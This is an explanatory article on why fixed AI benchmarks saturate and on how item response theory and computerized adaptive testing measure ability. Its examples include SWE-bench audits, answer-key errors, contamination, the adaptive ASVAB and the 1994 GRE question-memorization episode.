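# Adaptive and open-ended tests of AI capability, and whether they stay informative as models improve

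## Why fixed tests stop telling strong models apart

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for grading the answers. On most benchmarks, the score is the percentage of items a model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and regulators use them to compare models and follow the field's progress.

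Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning that every model faces the same items regardless of how strong it is or when it is tested. This works well as long as models still get a fair number of items wrong. On a 200-item test, a model that cuts its predecessor's error rate from 40% to 20% gains 40 items. A much later model that halves the error rate from 2% to 1% gains only two, a difference that can easily be due to chance. This loss of information when the best test-takers score near the maximum is called the ceiling effect.

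A benchmark is saturated when its top models score so close to the highest attainable score that nobody can reliably tell them apart. A clear case is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. On September 1, 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, put the five best models between 93.94% and 95.45%, a spread of three questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", along with many other text-only tests of science, math and coding.

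Scores can level off at the top for three reasons. The models may have mastered the skill. The test may have too few items to show the remaining differences. Or some items may be faulty, so even a perfect model would lose marks on them.

Mastery is the happy case, and a benchmark that gets there has done its job. It only covers what the items ask, though, and it need not mean perfection. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. (The question is something of a trick, and people miss it too.)

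### Too few items

How big does a gap have to be before it means anything? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. If a model answers a share s of n items correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between that score and the one it would get on the whole pool, is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

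An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a model's measured score should contain its true score about 95% of the time. For the leader on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.3 points for the first and fifth models. Their scores differ by only 1.5 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. The test would need around 1,700 items for a gap of that size to pass the usual 95% threshold.

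Miller recommends comparing two models item by item, which is an easy way to measure the difference between them more precisely. Models tend to do badly on the same items, so this comparison cancels the part of the noise that they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, the standard error of the GPQA difference drops to about 1.6 points, which is still too large to tell strong models apart.

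The formula can also make a test look more precise than it is. It assumes that the items are independent, but in reading-comprehension tests many questions share one passage. On DROP, a benchmark of this kind, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives invalid error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and GPQA Diamond is one of those. If a model gets a perfect score, the formula gives a standard error of zero regardless of how many items the test has.

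### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built a saturation index out of the same statistics and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. They take the best and the fifth-best score on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models score the same, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Its unusual term is n_eff, the effective number of items, which is set to the square root of the actual number. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the square root is meant to keep the largest ones from looking unsaturated merely because of their size.

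Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. With the square root of the item count (about 31.6) as the sample size, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1211 / 31.6), or 6.2 points. R is then 3 / 6.2 = 0.48, and the index is exp(−0.235) = 0.79, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. With all 1,000 items as the sample size, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, R rises to 2.7, and the index drops to 0.0006, which indicates hardly any saturation.

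The choice makes as much difference on real benchmarks. The table gives five cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through, and its last column shows the same calculation using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
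| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have a saturation index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reach 0.9. Counting every item can only lower the index, so 29 is a generous count. When they switched from √n to n as a sensitivity check, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands, from very low to very high. The study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence about how many are saturated.

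A second problem with the count is that the index does not measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, yet its leading models were tied at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call such a tie stagnation when the scores are not near the ceiling, but they admit that it is hard to distinguish in practice from a tie near the ceiling, because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of where their ceiling is.

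Larger tests were less saturated, and test size and age were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues put all the factors into one regression. Part of the size effect comes from the saturation index itself, because its formula includes the number of items. If the worked example had four times as many items and the same scores, its index would drop from 0.79 to 0.62. The age effect is modest. Of the benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five, and this trend is not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though age differences still make that comparison less clear.

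The study found no detectable benefit from three popular safeguards: keeping test items private, asking for free-form instead of multiple-choice answers, and avoiding items built from templates. The evidence is reasonably good for answer format, where the study compares 31 benchmarks with 28 of similar age. It is weaker for templates (14 against 46) and weakest for privacy (4 against 56). If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among the four private ones would fall from two to one, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect. The study therefore gives no reason to rely on secrecy alone, but it does not show that secrecy is useless.

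### Faulty items and the noise ceiling

Wrong answer keys and faulty grading keep even a flawless model from scoring 100%. The highest score such a model could earn on the test as it stands is called the noise ceiling. The best-documented examples come from coding benchmarks. In the SWE-bench family, a model gets a description of a bug or missing feature from a real software project and has to change the code, and hidden automated tests then pass or fail the result. This all-or-nothing grading also helps such benchmarks saturate.

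OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 500-task benchmark. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found 82 of them (59.4%) flawed. One hidden test, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, which suggests that the highest meaningful score is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

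OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the replacement benchmark's tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. In a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, 200 of these were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description called for one space and the hidden test required two.

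If a flawless model fails every broken task, the highest possible score is about 70%. But top scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, exceeding that limit.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that incomplete work passes. In OpenAI's audit, the agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding these tasks leaves 23% to 25% of the benchmark in which good work might fail, which raises the ceiling to roughly 75–77%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit of 100 random tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. A commenter there who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable, which would leave room for an honest score of 80%. However, according to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark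 in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's own history of changes. The 70% figure is best read as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, and it is unclear how much coding skill a score of 80.3% reflects.

Models can also score above a benchmark's noise ceiling by learning the errors in its labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages that models must sort into 16 categories, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. A perfect reader should therefore score about 89.5%, but the best reported score is 98.8%. The training and test pages come from the same collection and contain the same kinds of error, so a model trained on them learns to reproduce the answer key's mistakes. Over a third of the test pages also have a near-copy in the training set. After Larson and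 Leach fixed all the defects they had found and retrained 13 models, the best scored 96.5%.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests in which a system must pick the right meaning of a word in context, points out that even a few percent of wrong labels start to decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of one another. Such errors are slow to go away. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that developers freeze answer keys at release and later benchmarks copy them, mistakes included.

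A leaderboard alone doesn't show which of these causes produced a tie. If the test was too small, more items of the same kind will separate the models. If the items are faulty, someone has to read the remaining failures one by one, as OpenAI's engineers did. It is fair to say that the models have mastered the skill being tested only if they still tie near 100% on a large test without faulty items.

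### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close equivalents. OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, which gives them an advantage over other students even if they don't memorize everything. Benchmarks on the open internet are especially exposed because developers train models on much of its content.

To see how far this had gone with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the official fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to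 the software gaining such a parameter around version 4.1.

Models do not always recite a test's answers when those answers are public, though. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* compared models' scores before and after experts corrected 211 labels in a word-meaning test. A model that had memorized the old labels should have lost marks on those items, but GPT-5.5 gained marks on 190 of them and lost marks on 5.

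### Three criteria for judging a test

Any design that promises to outlast fixed tests has to answer for three properties.

A test is stable if repeating it, with another run of the model or another draw of items, gives nearly the same scores and the same ranking. A fixed test with thousands of independent items is quite stable, but one with 198 items is not, at least when comparing the leading models.

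Comparability over time means that the same score represents the same level of ability this year as it did three years ago. Fixed tests have an advantage here because their items never change, but it lasts only as long as the test stays in use. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, as The Decoder reported, and overtook a competitor, even though the agent had not changed.

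A test resists contamination if its results stay valid after test material has leaked into training. Fixed public tests are weakest on this criterion. The obvious remedy is to write new items, but that makes scores harder to compare over time, because nobody knows in advance whether the new items are as hard as the old ones.

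## How item response theory measures ability and where its precision runs out

A score of 80% can come from a strong test-taker on a hard test or a weaker one on an easy test. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate these cases. They predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties, with ability and difficulty on the same scale. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory for testing people. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that most large national and international school assessments now use it, including PISA. The formulas are the same when the test-taker is a language model.

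### From one parameter to four

The simplest version comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Rasch gave each person a proficiency ξ and each item a difficulty δ, both positive numbers, and looked for a function of their ratio that rises from 0 to 1. The simplest one he knew, as *The History of Educational Measurement* (2026) recounts, was

p = ξ / (ξ + δ)

where p is the probability of a right answer. Someone with a proficiency of 3 gets an item of difficulty 1 right three times out of four. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are just ξ/δ, so a person with twice the proficiency has twice the odds on every item.

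Modern texts take logarithms and write θ for ln ξ (ability) and b for ln δ (difficulty). The formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) = logistic(θ − b)

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when ability is three units higher. The graph of this chance against ability is an S-shaped line called the item characteristic curve.

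In the Rasch model all these curves have the same shape, and a harder item simply has its curve further to the right. Real items are less uniform, because some separate strong from weak test-takers much more sharply than others. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, to allow for this:

p = logistic(a(θ − b))

The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, works through an item of difficulty b = 1. With a = 0.5, moving from an ability of −3 to 3 raises the chance of success from 12% to 73%. With a = 1, the same move raises it from 2% to 88%.

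In 1952, Frederic Lord of Educational Testing Service published a two-parameter model that used the cumulative normal curve. Allan Birnbaum replaced this with the logistic curve, which has almost the same shape and is easier to handle mathematically. In 1968 he set out the one-, two- and three-parameter forms that testers still use.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination parameter a. Researchers commonly set the scale so that a reference group of test-takers has a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts an ability of 2 two standard deviations above that group's average.

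On multiple-choice tests, even someone who knows nothing gets some items right. Birnbaum's third parameter, c, puts a floor under the curve:

p = c + (1 − c) · logistic(a(θ − b))

With four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25. The difficulty b is then the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between c and 1, here 62.5%.

Something similar happens at the top. Strong test-takers occasionally slip, and sometimes they are right and the answer key is wrong. A fourth parameter, d, which Barton and Lord described in 1981, stops the curve short of 1:

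p = c + (d − c) · logistic(a(θ − b))

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used this model to look for wrong answer keys in about 21,000 items, using answers from 114 AI models. On a sound item d is usually close to 1, but on a mislabeled one the strongest models are repeatedly marked wrong, which lowers d. A low d doesn't prove the key is wrong, because the item may be ambiguous or too hard for even the best models. The study ranked items by how much better a curve with d = 0 fit the answers than one with d = 1. Of the top 200, 95% were mislabeled, not counting items without a single defensible answer. GPT-5.4 made these verdicts after weighing the judgments of several strong models. This check is not fully independent, because the ranking also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key.

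### The case for fewer parameters

Extra parameters let the curves fit the data better, but the model then loses a property that Rasch came to see as essential, which he called specific objectivity. Suppose a test-taker gets exactly one of two items right. Under the Rasch model, the odds that it was the first item are e^(b₂ − b₁). These odds don't depend on ability, so weak and strong groups should give the same comparison of the two items, apart from chance.

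When items differ in discrimination, their curves cross, so which item is harder depends on the test-taker's ability. Suppose one item has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5. A test-taker with ability −2 has a 27% chance of answering the first correctly and less than a 1% chance on the second. For a test-taker with ability 2, the chances are 73% and 95%.

This led to decades of argument among testing experts. *The History of Educational Measurement* describes a 1992 debate in which Benjamin Wright defended the Rasch model with the rule "data must fit, else get better data". Ronald Hambleton replied that a model has to fit the data, and that Lord had already rejected the one-parameter version because it fitted his data worse. One-parameter models are now the most popular among testing organizations, mainly because they are easy to use and work with modest samples.

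Estimating discrimination can help identify mislabeled items in AI benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to language models' answers and found that many items with low discrimination were mislabeled. A Rasch model would give those items the same weight as good ones.

### Scoring people who took different tests

Before scoring anyone, testers have to estimate the item parameters from earlier test-takers' answers, a step called calibration. A test-taker's score is then the ability level that makes their answers most probable.

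This calculation relies on local independence, the assumption that once you know someone's ability, their answer to one item tells you nothing more about their answer to another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers:

L(θ) = ∏ pⱼ^uⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)^(1 − uⱼ)

Here uⱼ is 1 if the answer to item j is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ability with the highest L is the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the two-parameter model, the slope of ln L is zero at that point when

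Σ aⱼ(uⱼ − pⱼ) = 0

In other words, the number of right answers, weighted by discrimination, equals the number that the model predicts.

Baker gives an example with three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The test-taker gets the first and third right. Baker starts from a guess of θ = 1, which predicts success rates of 88%, 77% and 50%. Those rates are too high for someone who missed the second item, so the first correction lowers the estimate to 0.23. The next raises it to 0.32, where it stays.

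The equation doesn't require everyone to take the same items. For example, someone with an ability of 0 can expect to get 88% on a ten-item Rasch test where every item has a difficulty of −2, and 27% on one where every item has a difficulty of 1. Both results point to an ability of about 0, although chance affects each result and the two tests are not equally precise. Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* describes 50 or more people taking a computerized test at once, each with a different random set of items and a score that accounts for the difficulty of that set.

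This property, called invariance, is the theory's main attraction for anyone who wants scores to stay comparable over time. In principle, testers can replace worn-out items and keep the same scale. They can also choose each item based on the answers so far, as adaptive tests do.

Invariance holds only if all the items measure the same ability and their parameters are on a common scale. Edwards, Houts and Cai (2017), in *A Diagnostic Procedure to Detect Departures from Local Independence*, stress that the advantages of the theory depend on strong assumptions like these. Local independence fails on reading tests like DROP, where many questions share a passage. Another example, from NCES, the US education statistics agency, is that responses to an item may depend on its position in the test booklet.

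If every test-taker gets a group of ten questions either all right or all wrong, the group provides only as much evidence as one question, but the formulas count it as ten. On a test made up of such groups, the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Leaked items are also a problem. Chen and colleagues note that testers can monitor item parameters over time, because a leak may change them. This can work when a few items leak and become easier relative to the rest. But suppose an entire benchmark leaks into a model's training data and every item becomes one unit easier for that model. The formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so right and wrong answers alone can't distinguish this model from an uncontaminated one whose ability is one unit higher.

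### How much an answer is worth

In the scoring equation, each answer contributes a(u − p) to the slope of ln L. If a test-taker has a 99.9% chance of getting an item right and does so, the contribution is close to zero, so the answer hardly changes the estimate.

The variance of this contribution is the Fisher information of the item. Since u is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), and multiplying it by a scales the variance by a²:

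I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up. The standard error of the estimated ability is then approximately

SE(θ) = 1 / √(total information)

An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, so that the chance of success, p, is 0.5. Its information is then a²/4, where a is its discrimination, so doubling a provides as much information as using four times as many items. The item loses about 81% of its peak information when p reaches 0.95, and about 96% when p reaches 0.99.

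In a test of 100 items, all with a = 1.5 and b = 0, each item provides 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information about a test-taker with an ability of 0. The total is 56.25, and the standard error is 0.13. At an ability of 2, the chance of success on each item is 95.3%, which reduces the total to 10.2 and raises the standard error to 0.31. At an ability of 4, the chance is 99.75%. The total falls to 0.55, about as much as a single item provides at 0, and the standard error rises to 1.34.

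| Ability | Expected right answers (of 100) | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error with d = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.13 | almost 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 82 | 0.17 | almost 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 95 | 0.31 | 0.8% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 0.64 | 33% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 99.75 | 1.34 | 78% | 4.08 |

This loss of precision is the ceiling effect. Percentage scores hide it because their standard error shrinks as ability rises, from 5 points for a test-taker at 0 to 0.5 points for one at 4. But the score differences between ability levels shrink even more. Going from an ability of 0 to 1 adds 32 right answers, while going from 3 to 4 adds less than one.

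The last column shows the effect of allowing for occasional slips or wrong answer keys. It uses the general formula for Fisher information, which divides the curve's squared slope by p(1 − p). If even a flawless test-taker has a 2% chance of losing the mark on any item, the standard error barely changes at an ability of 0 but triples at 4. A strong test-taker's rare misses could be slips or wrong keys, so they are weak evidence about ability. Guessing also reduces information, but mostly lower on the scale. For an item with a = 1.5, Baker finds that a 20% chance of guessing right cuts the information at the item's difficulty from 0.56 to 0.375.

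A test can therefore be nearly useless for one group of test-takers and excellent for another. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that it is fine for a few top models to score 90% or more on a benchmark if it still separates weak, average and strong models. On one of their proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On MATH-500, the same three scored within four points of one another. This is a fair defense of a benchmark meant for the whole field, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to compare the top few models.

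### Perfect scores

At the very top of the ability scale, even the large standard errors in the table understate the uncertainty, because they apply only when a finite estimate exists. When every answer is right, raising θ always makes the answers more probable, so the likelihood has no peak and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Baker explains that scoring programs have to detect such cases and leave them out of the analysis. On the 100-item test, 78% of test-takers with an ability of 4 would get every answer right.

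The estimates just below a perfect score are also far apart. The estimate is 2.32 with 97 right answers, 2.59 with 98, 3.06 with 99, and infinite with 100. In the middle of the scale, going from 50 to 51 right answers raises the estimate by only 0.03.

The usual solution is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the answers with a prior, an assumption about how ability is distributed among test-takers. In *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, Briggs describes two versions. One takes the most probable ability given the answers and the prior, and the other takes the average of all possible abilities, weighted by their probability. Both give a finite result for a perfect score.

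However, that result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability for someone with 100 right answers is 2.67. With the same answers, it rises to 3.44 if the standard deviation is 2 and to 3.90 if it is 3. The answers rule out low abilities, but only the prior makes very high ones improbable. Two models with true abilities of 4 and 6 would also get identical estimates if both had a perfect score, even though they might perform very differently on harder work.

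### One wrong key on an easy item

Errors in the answer key distort the estimates of strong test-takers most. Suppose a test has 20 items of difficulty 0 and 4 items of difficulty 4, all with discrimination a = 1.5. A strong model that gets all the easy items and two of the hard ones right has an estimated ability of 4.03. If the key to one of the easy items is wrong, the model loses that mark and its estimate falls to 3.38, or by about one standard error. A test-taker near 0 who loses a mark this way drops by about 0.13, because the estimate also depends on many other items at that level.

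The two-parameter IRT model weights each answer by the item's discrimination, not its difficulty. Missing an easy item, however unlikely, therefore lowers an AI model's ability estimate as much as missing a hard item with the same discrimination.

A wrongly marked answer lowers the ability estimate less if calibration has given the faulty item a low discrimination. Setting the fourth parameter, d, below 1 also reduces the effect. With d = 0.98 for every item, the same answers, including the wrongly marked one, give an estimate of 3.98 instead of 3.38. However, genuine failures on easy items then count for less too, which causes the loss of precision shown in the last column of the table.

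### What harder items add

Rescoring a saturated benchmark with IRT cannot make it informative again. If all the items have the same discrimination and every model takes the same test, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so the ranking matches the one from percentage scores. When discriminations differ, IRT weights the items differently, which can make better use of the answers and may change the ranking. But this works only if the models' answers vary. Before fitting its curves, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* discarded 1,685 items, about 8% of the total, because every generative model had given the same answer. Most of these were items that all the models got right.

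The theory is more useful for deciding which items to add. Adding 20 items of difficulty 4 to the 100-item test, again with a = 1.5, reduces the standard error at an ability of 4 from 1.34 to 0.29. The same reduction would take about 2,000 additional items of difficulty 0.

The new items only raise the ceiling, though. On the extended test, the standard error rises from 0.70 at an ability of 6 to about 3 at an ability of 8. Better estimation cannot create information above the hardest items, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. Calibrating those items also requires test-takers who sometimes solve them. If every model fails an item, its maximum-likelihood difficulty is infinite, just as a perfect scorer's ability is, so the item cannot be placed on the scale until some model solves it.

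## How computerized adaptive testing works and what human testing learned from it

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) chooses each item based on the test-taker's previous answers. It aims to give each person items they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, because those answers provide the most information about ability. This requires a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known. Testing organizations have used CAT for large exams since the early 1990s, so there is a long record of its benefits and failures.

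### The algorithm

Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the steps that most adaptive tests share:

1. Set a starting estimate of ability, usually the average for the people expected to take the test.
2. Find the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Give the item and mark the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate and its standard error.
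5. Stop if the stopping rule is met. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

An adaptive test can stop after a fixed number of items or when the standard error of the ability estimate reaches a target. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 among test-takers, a standard error of 0.316 corresponds to a reliability of 1 − 0.316² = 0.90. This was one of the targets that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in simulations in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

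An example bank has 17 items with difficulties from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and every item has discrimination a = 1.5. With equal discrimination, step 2 picks the item closest in difficulty to the current ability estimate. Each estimate is the most probable ability under a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior counts as one unit of information, so the standard error is 1 / √(1 + total information).

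| Item | Difficulty | Answer | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.75 | right | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.25 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | right | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1.5 | wrong | 1.01 | 0.50 |

Six items with difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2 would give a standard error of 0.61 at this ability. Matching the adaptive result would take 10 or 11 evenly spread items.

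### A test-taker stronger than the bank

If someone gets every item right, the first three steps are the same, and then the items get harder until the test reaches the hardest ones in the bank.

| Items answered | Difficulty of the last item | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.72 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.18 | 0.55 |
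| 8 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2.26 | 0.53 |
| 17 | −2 | 2.29 | 0.53 |

After the seventh item, the hardest questions have been used, and the remaining ten change very little. With a stopping rule of 0.5, the first test-taker would finish after one more item, whatever the answer, but this test-taker would use up the whole bank without reaching the target.

Even the final standard error of 0.53 greatly understates the uncertainty. A test-taker with a true ability of 4 has an 85% chance of getting all 17 items right, which would give an estimate of 2.29, more than three standard errors too low. The standard error is too small because the formula calculates the information at the estimate of 2.29 instead of at the true ability of 4, where the entire bank provides only 0.34 units.

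This is one reason the US military chose a fixed length for the adaptive version of its entrance exam, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). According to the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006), informative items tend to cluster in a limited range of ability, so testing to a precision target means long tests for people outside that range, with each extra item adding very little precision. The developers also wanted to avoid explaining to the public why some applicants had to answer more questions than others.

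A fixed length needs to be enforced, though. Bayesian estimates start near the average and move away only as answers come in, so a weak applicant could get a nearly average score by answering one or two items and then letting the time run out. The military's scoring program therefore lowers the score of an unfinished test to the score expected if the applicant had guessed at random on the remaining items.

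### How much shorter adaptive tests are

The adaptive ASVAB uses 10 or 15 scored items per subject. Across the subjects that it tests adaptively, that makes 120 items, compared with 200 on paper. In simulations with 1,900 artificial applicants, the adaptive version was the more reliable one in every subject. Word Knowledge, for example, reached a reliability of 0.93 with 15 items, against 0.90 for the 35-item paper test. (Reliability here is the correlation between two simulated sittings.)

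Simulations assume that the IRT model is correct, so evidence from real recruits matters more. In 1988–89, the military randomly assigned 2,090 Navy recruits to take either two adaptive forms or two paper forms, five weeks apart. After researchers excluded recruits who had incomplete results or seemed unmotivated, 687 remained in each group. Scores on the two adaptive forms agreed significantly better than scores on the two paper forms in six of the eight subjects with adaptive tests, with no significant difference in the other two. The adaptive and paper tests also appeared to measure the same skills, since the correlations between their scores did not differ significantly from 1 after correction for measurement error.

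The Defense Manpower Data Center describes the adaptive tests as equally or more precise at half the length. They actually use 40% fewer items, but that figure understates the gain because the shorter tests were often more precise too. In General Science, the correlation between forms was 0.84 with 15 adaptive items and 0.74 with 25 paper items. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to estimate how test length affects reliability, the paper test would need about 48 items to match the adaptive test's correlation.

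Part of this gain comes from using the most discriminating items in the bank, rather than from matching difficulty to ability. A fixed test made from those items would improve too. In the simulations, the adaptive Shop Information test had a reliability of 0.87, against 0.65 for the paper test, though both had ten items.

### Very high and very low scorers

Fixed tests usually concentrate their items around average ability, so adaptive tests can improve precision most at the extremes. In the military's simulations, the first versions of two item banks gave less precise scores than the paper test in the middle of the range. After the developers added items to both, the adaptive tests were at least as precise as paper in every subject. The study of real recruits is weaker evidence about the extremes, particularly the low end, because everyone in it had already passed the exam to join the Navy.

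The extent of this advantage depends on the items in the bank. The ASVAB's developers aimed for equal numbers of items at every difficulty, but the algorithm never used many of the very easy and very hard ones. The bulletin therefore recommends that future banks concentrate on medium difficulty, as paper tests do. That suits an exam that mostly has to sort average applicants, but not one meant to distinguish among the strongest test-takers.

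### Multistage testing

Choosing every question separately has practical drawbacks. Applicants taking the adaptive ASVAB cannot skip a question or return to an earlier one, because each answer determines what comes next. Questions about the same passage are also hard to keep together.

Multistage testing adapts between blocks of items. Everyone starts with a block of mixed or medium difficulty, and the result determines whether the next block is easier or harder. Test-takers can move back and forth within a block, and experts can review each block before test-takers see it. The GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools, has worked this way since 2011. In both verbal and math, the difficulty of the second section depends on performance on the first.

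PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, adopted multistage testing for reading in 2018. Each student first received one of eight core blocks of questions. According to NCES, the student's answers in that block and the following stage affected which questions came later. The OECD extended adaptive testing to mathematics in 2022, but only in countries that took the test on computers.

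In a simulation reported in *Introduction of Multistage Adaptive Testing Design in PISA 2018* (Yamamoto, Shin and Khorramdel, 2019), the adaptive design improved measurement precision only slightly, by 4–5% overall and by up to 10% for the strongest and weakest readers. A test that adapts at only a couple of points has much less room to adjust than one that adapts after every answer.

### The 1994 GRE leak

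A paper exam can use new questions on each date, but an adaptive test that runs almost every day has to draw repeatedly on the same bank of questions, and it shows the most informative ones most often.

Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive GRE in November 1993. The next year Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent about 20 employees to take it once each and memorize what they could. They remembered 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan showed the result to ETS, which suspended the computer test for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. ETS also planned more item pools and hundreds more questions, The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported.

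ETS sued Kaplan over copyright, and Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and promising not to do it again. But *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that the judge noted Kaplan had proved its point that some questions had reappeared often enough to make cheating possible.

*ETS and Test Cheating*, an account of the court papers by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, adds that ETS used a single pool of questions for about the first ten months. Two ETS test developers had warned a year before the launch that groups might memorize parts of the pool and combine them.

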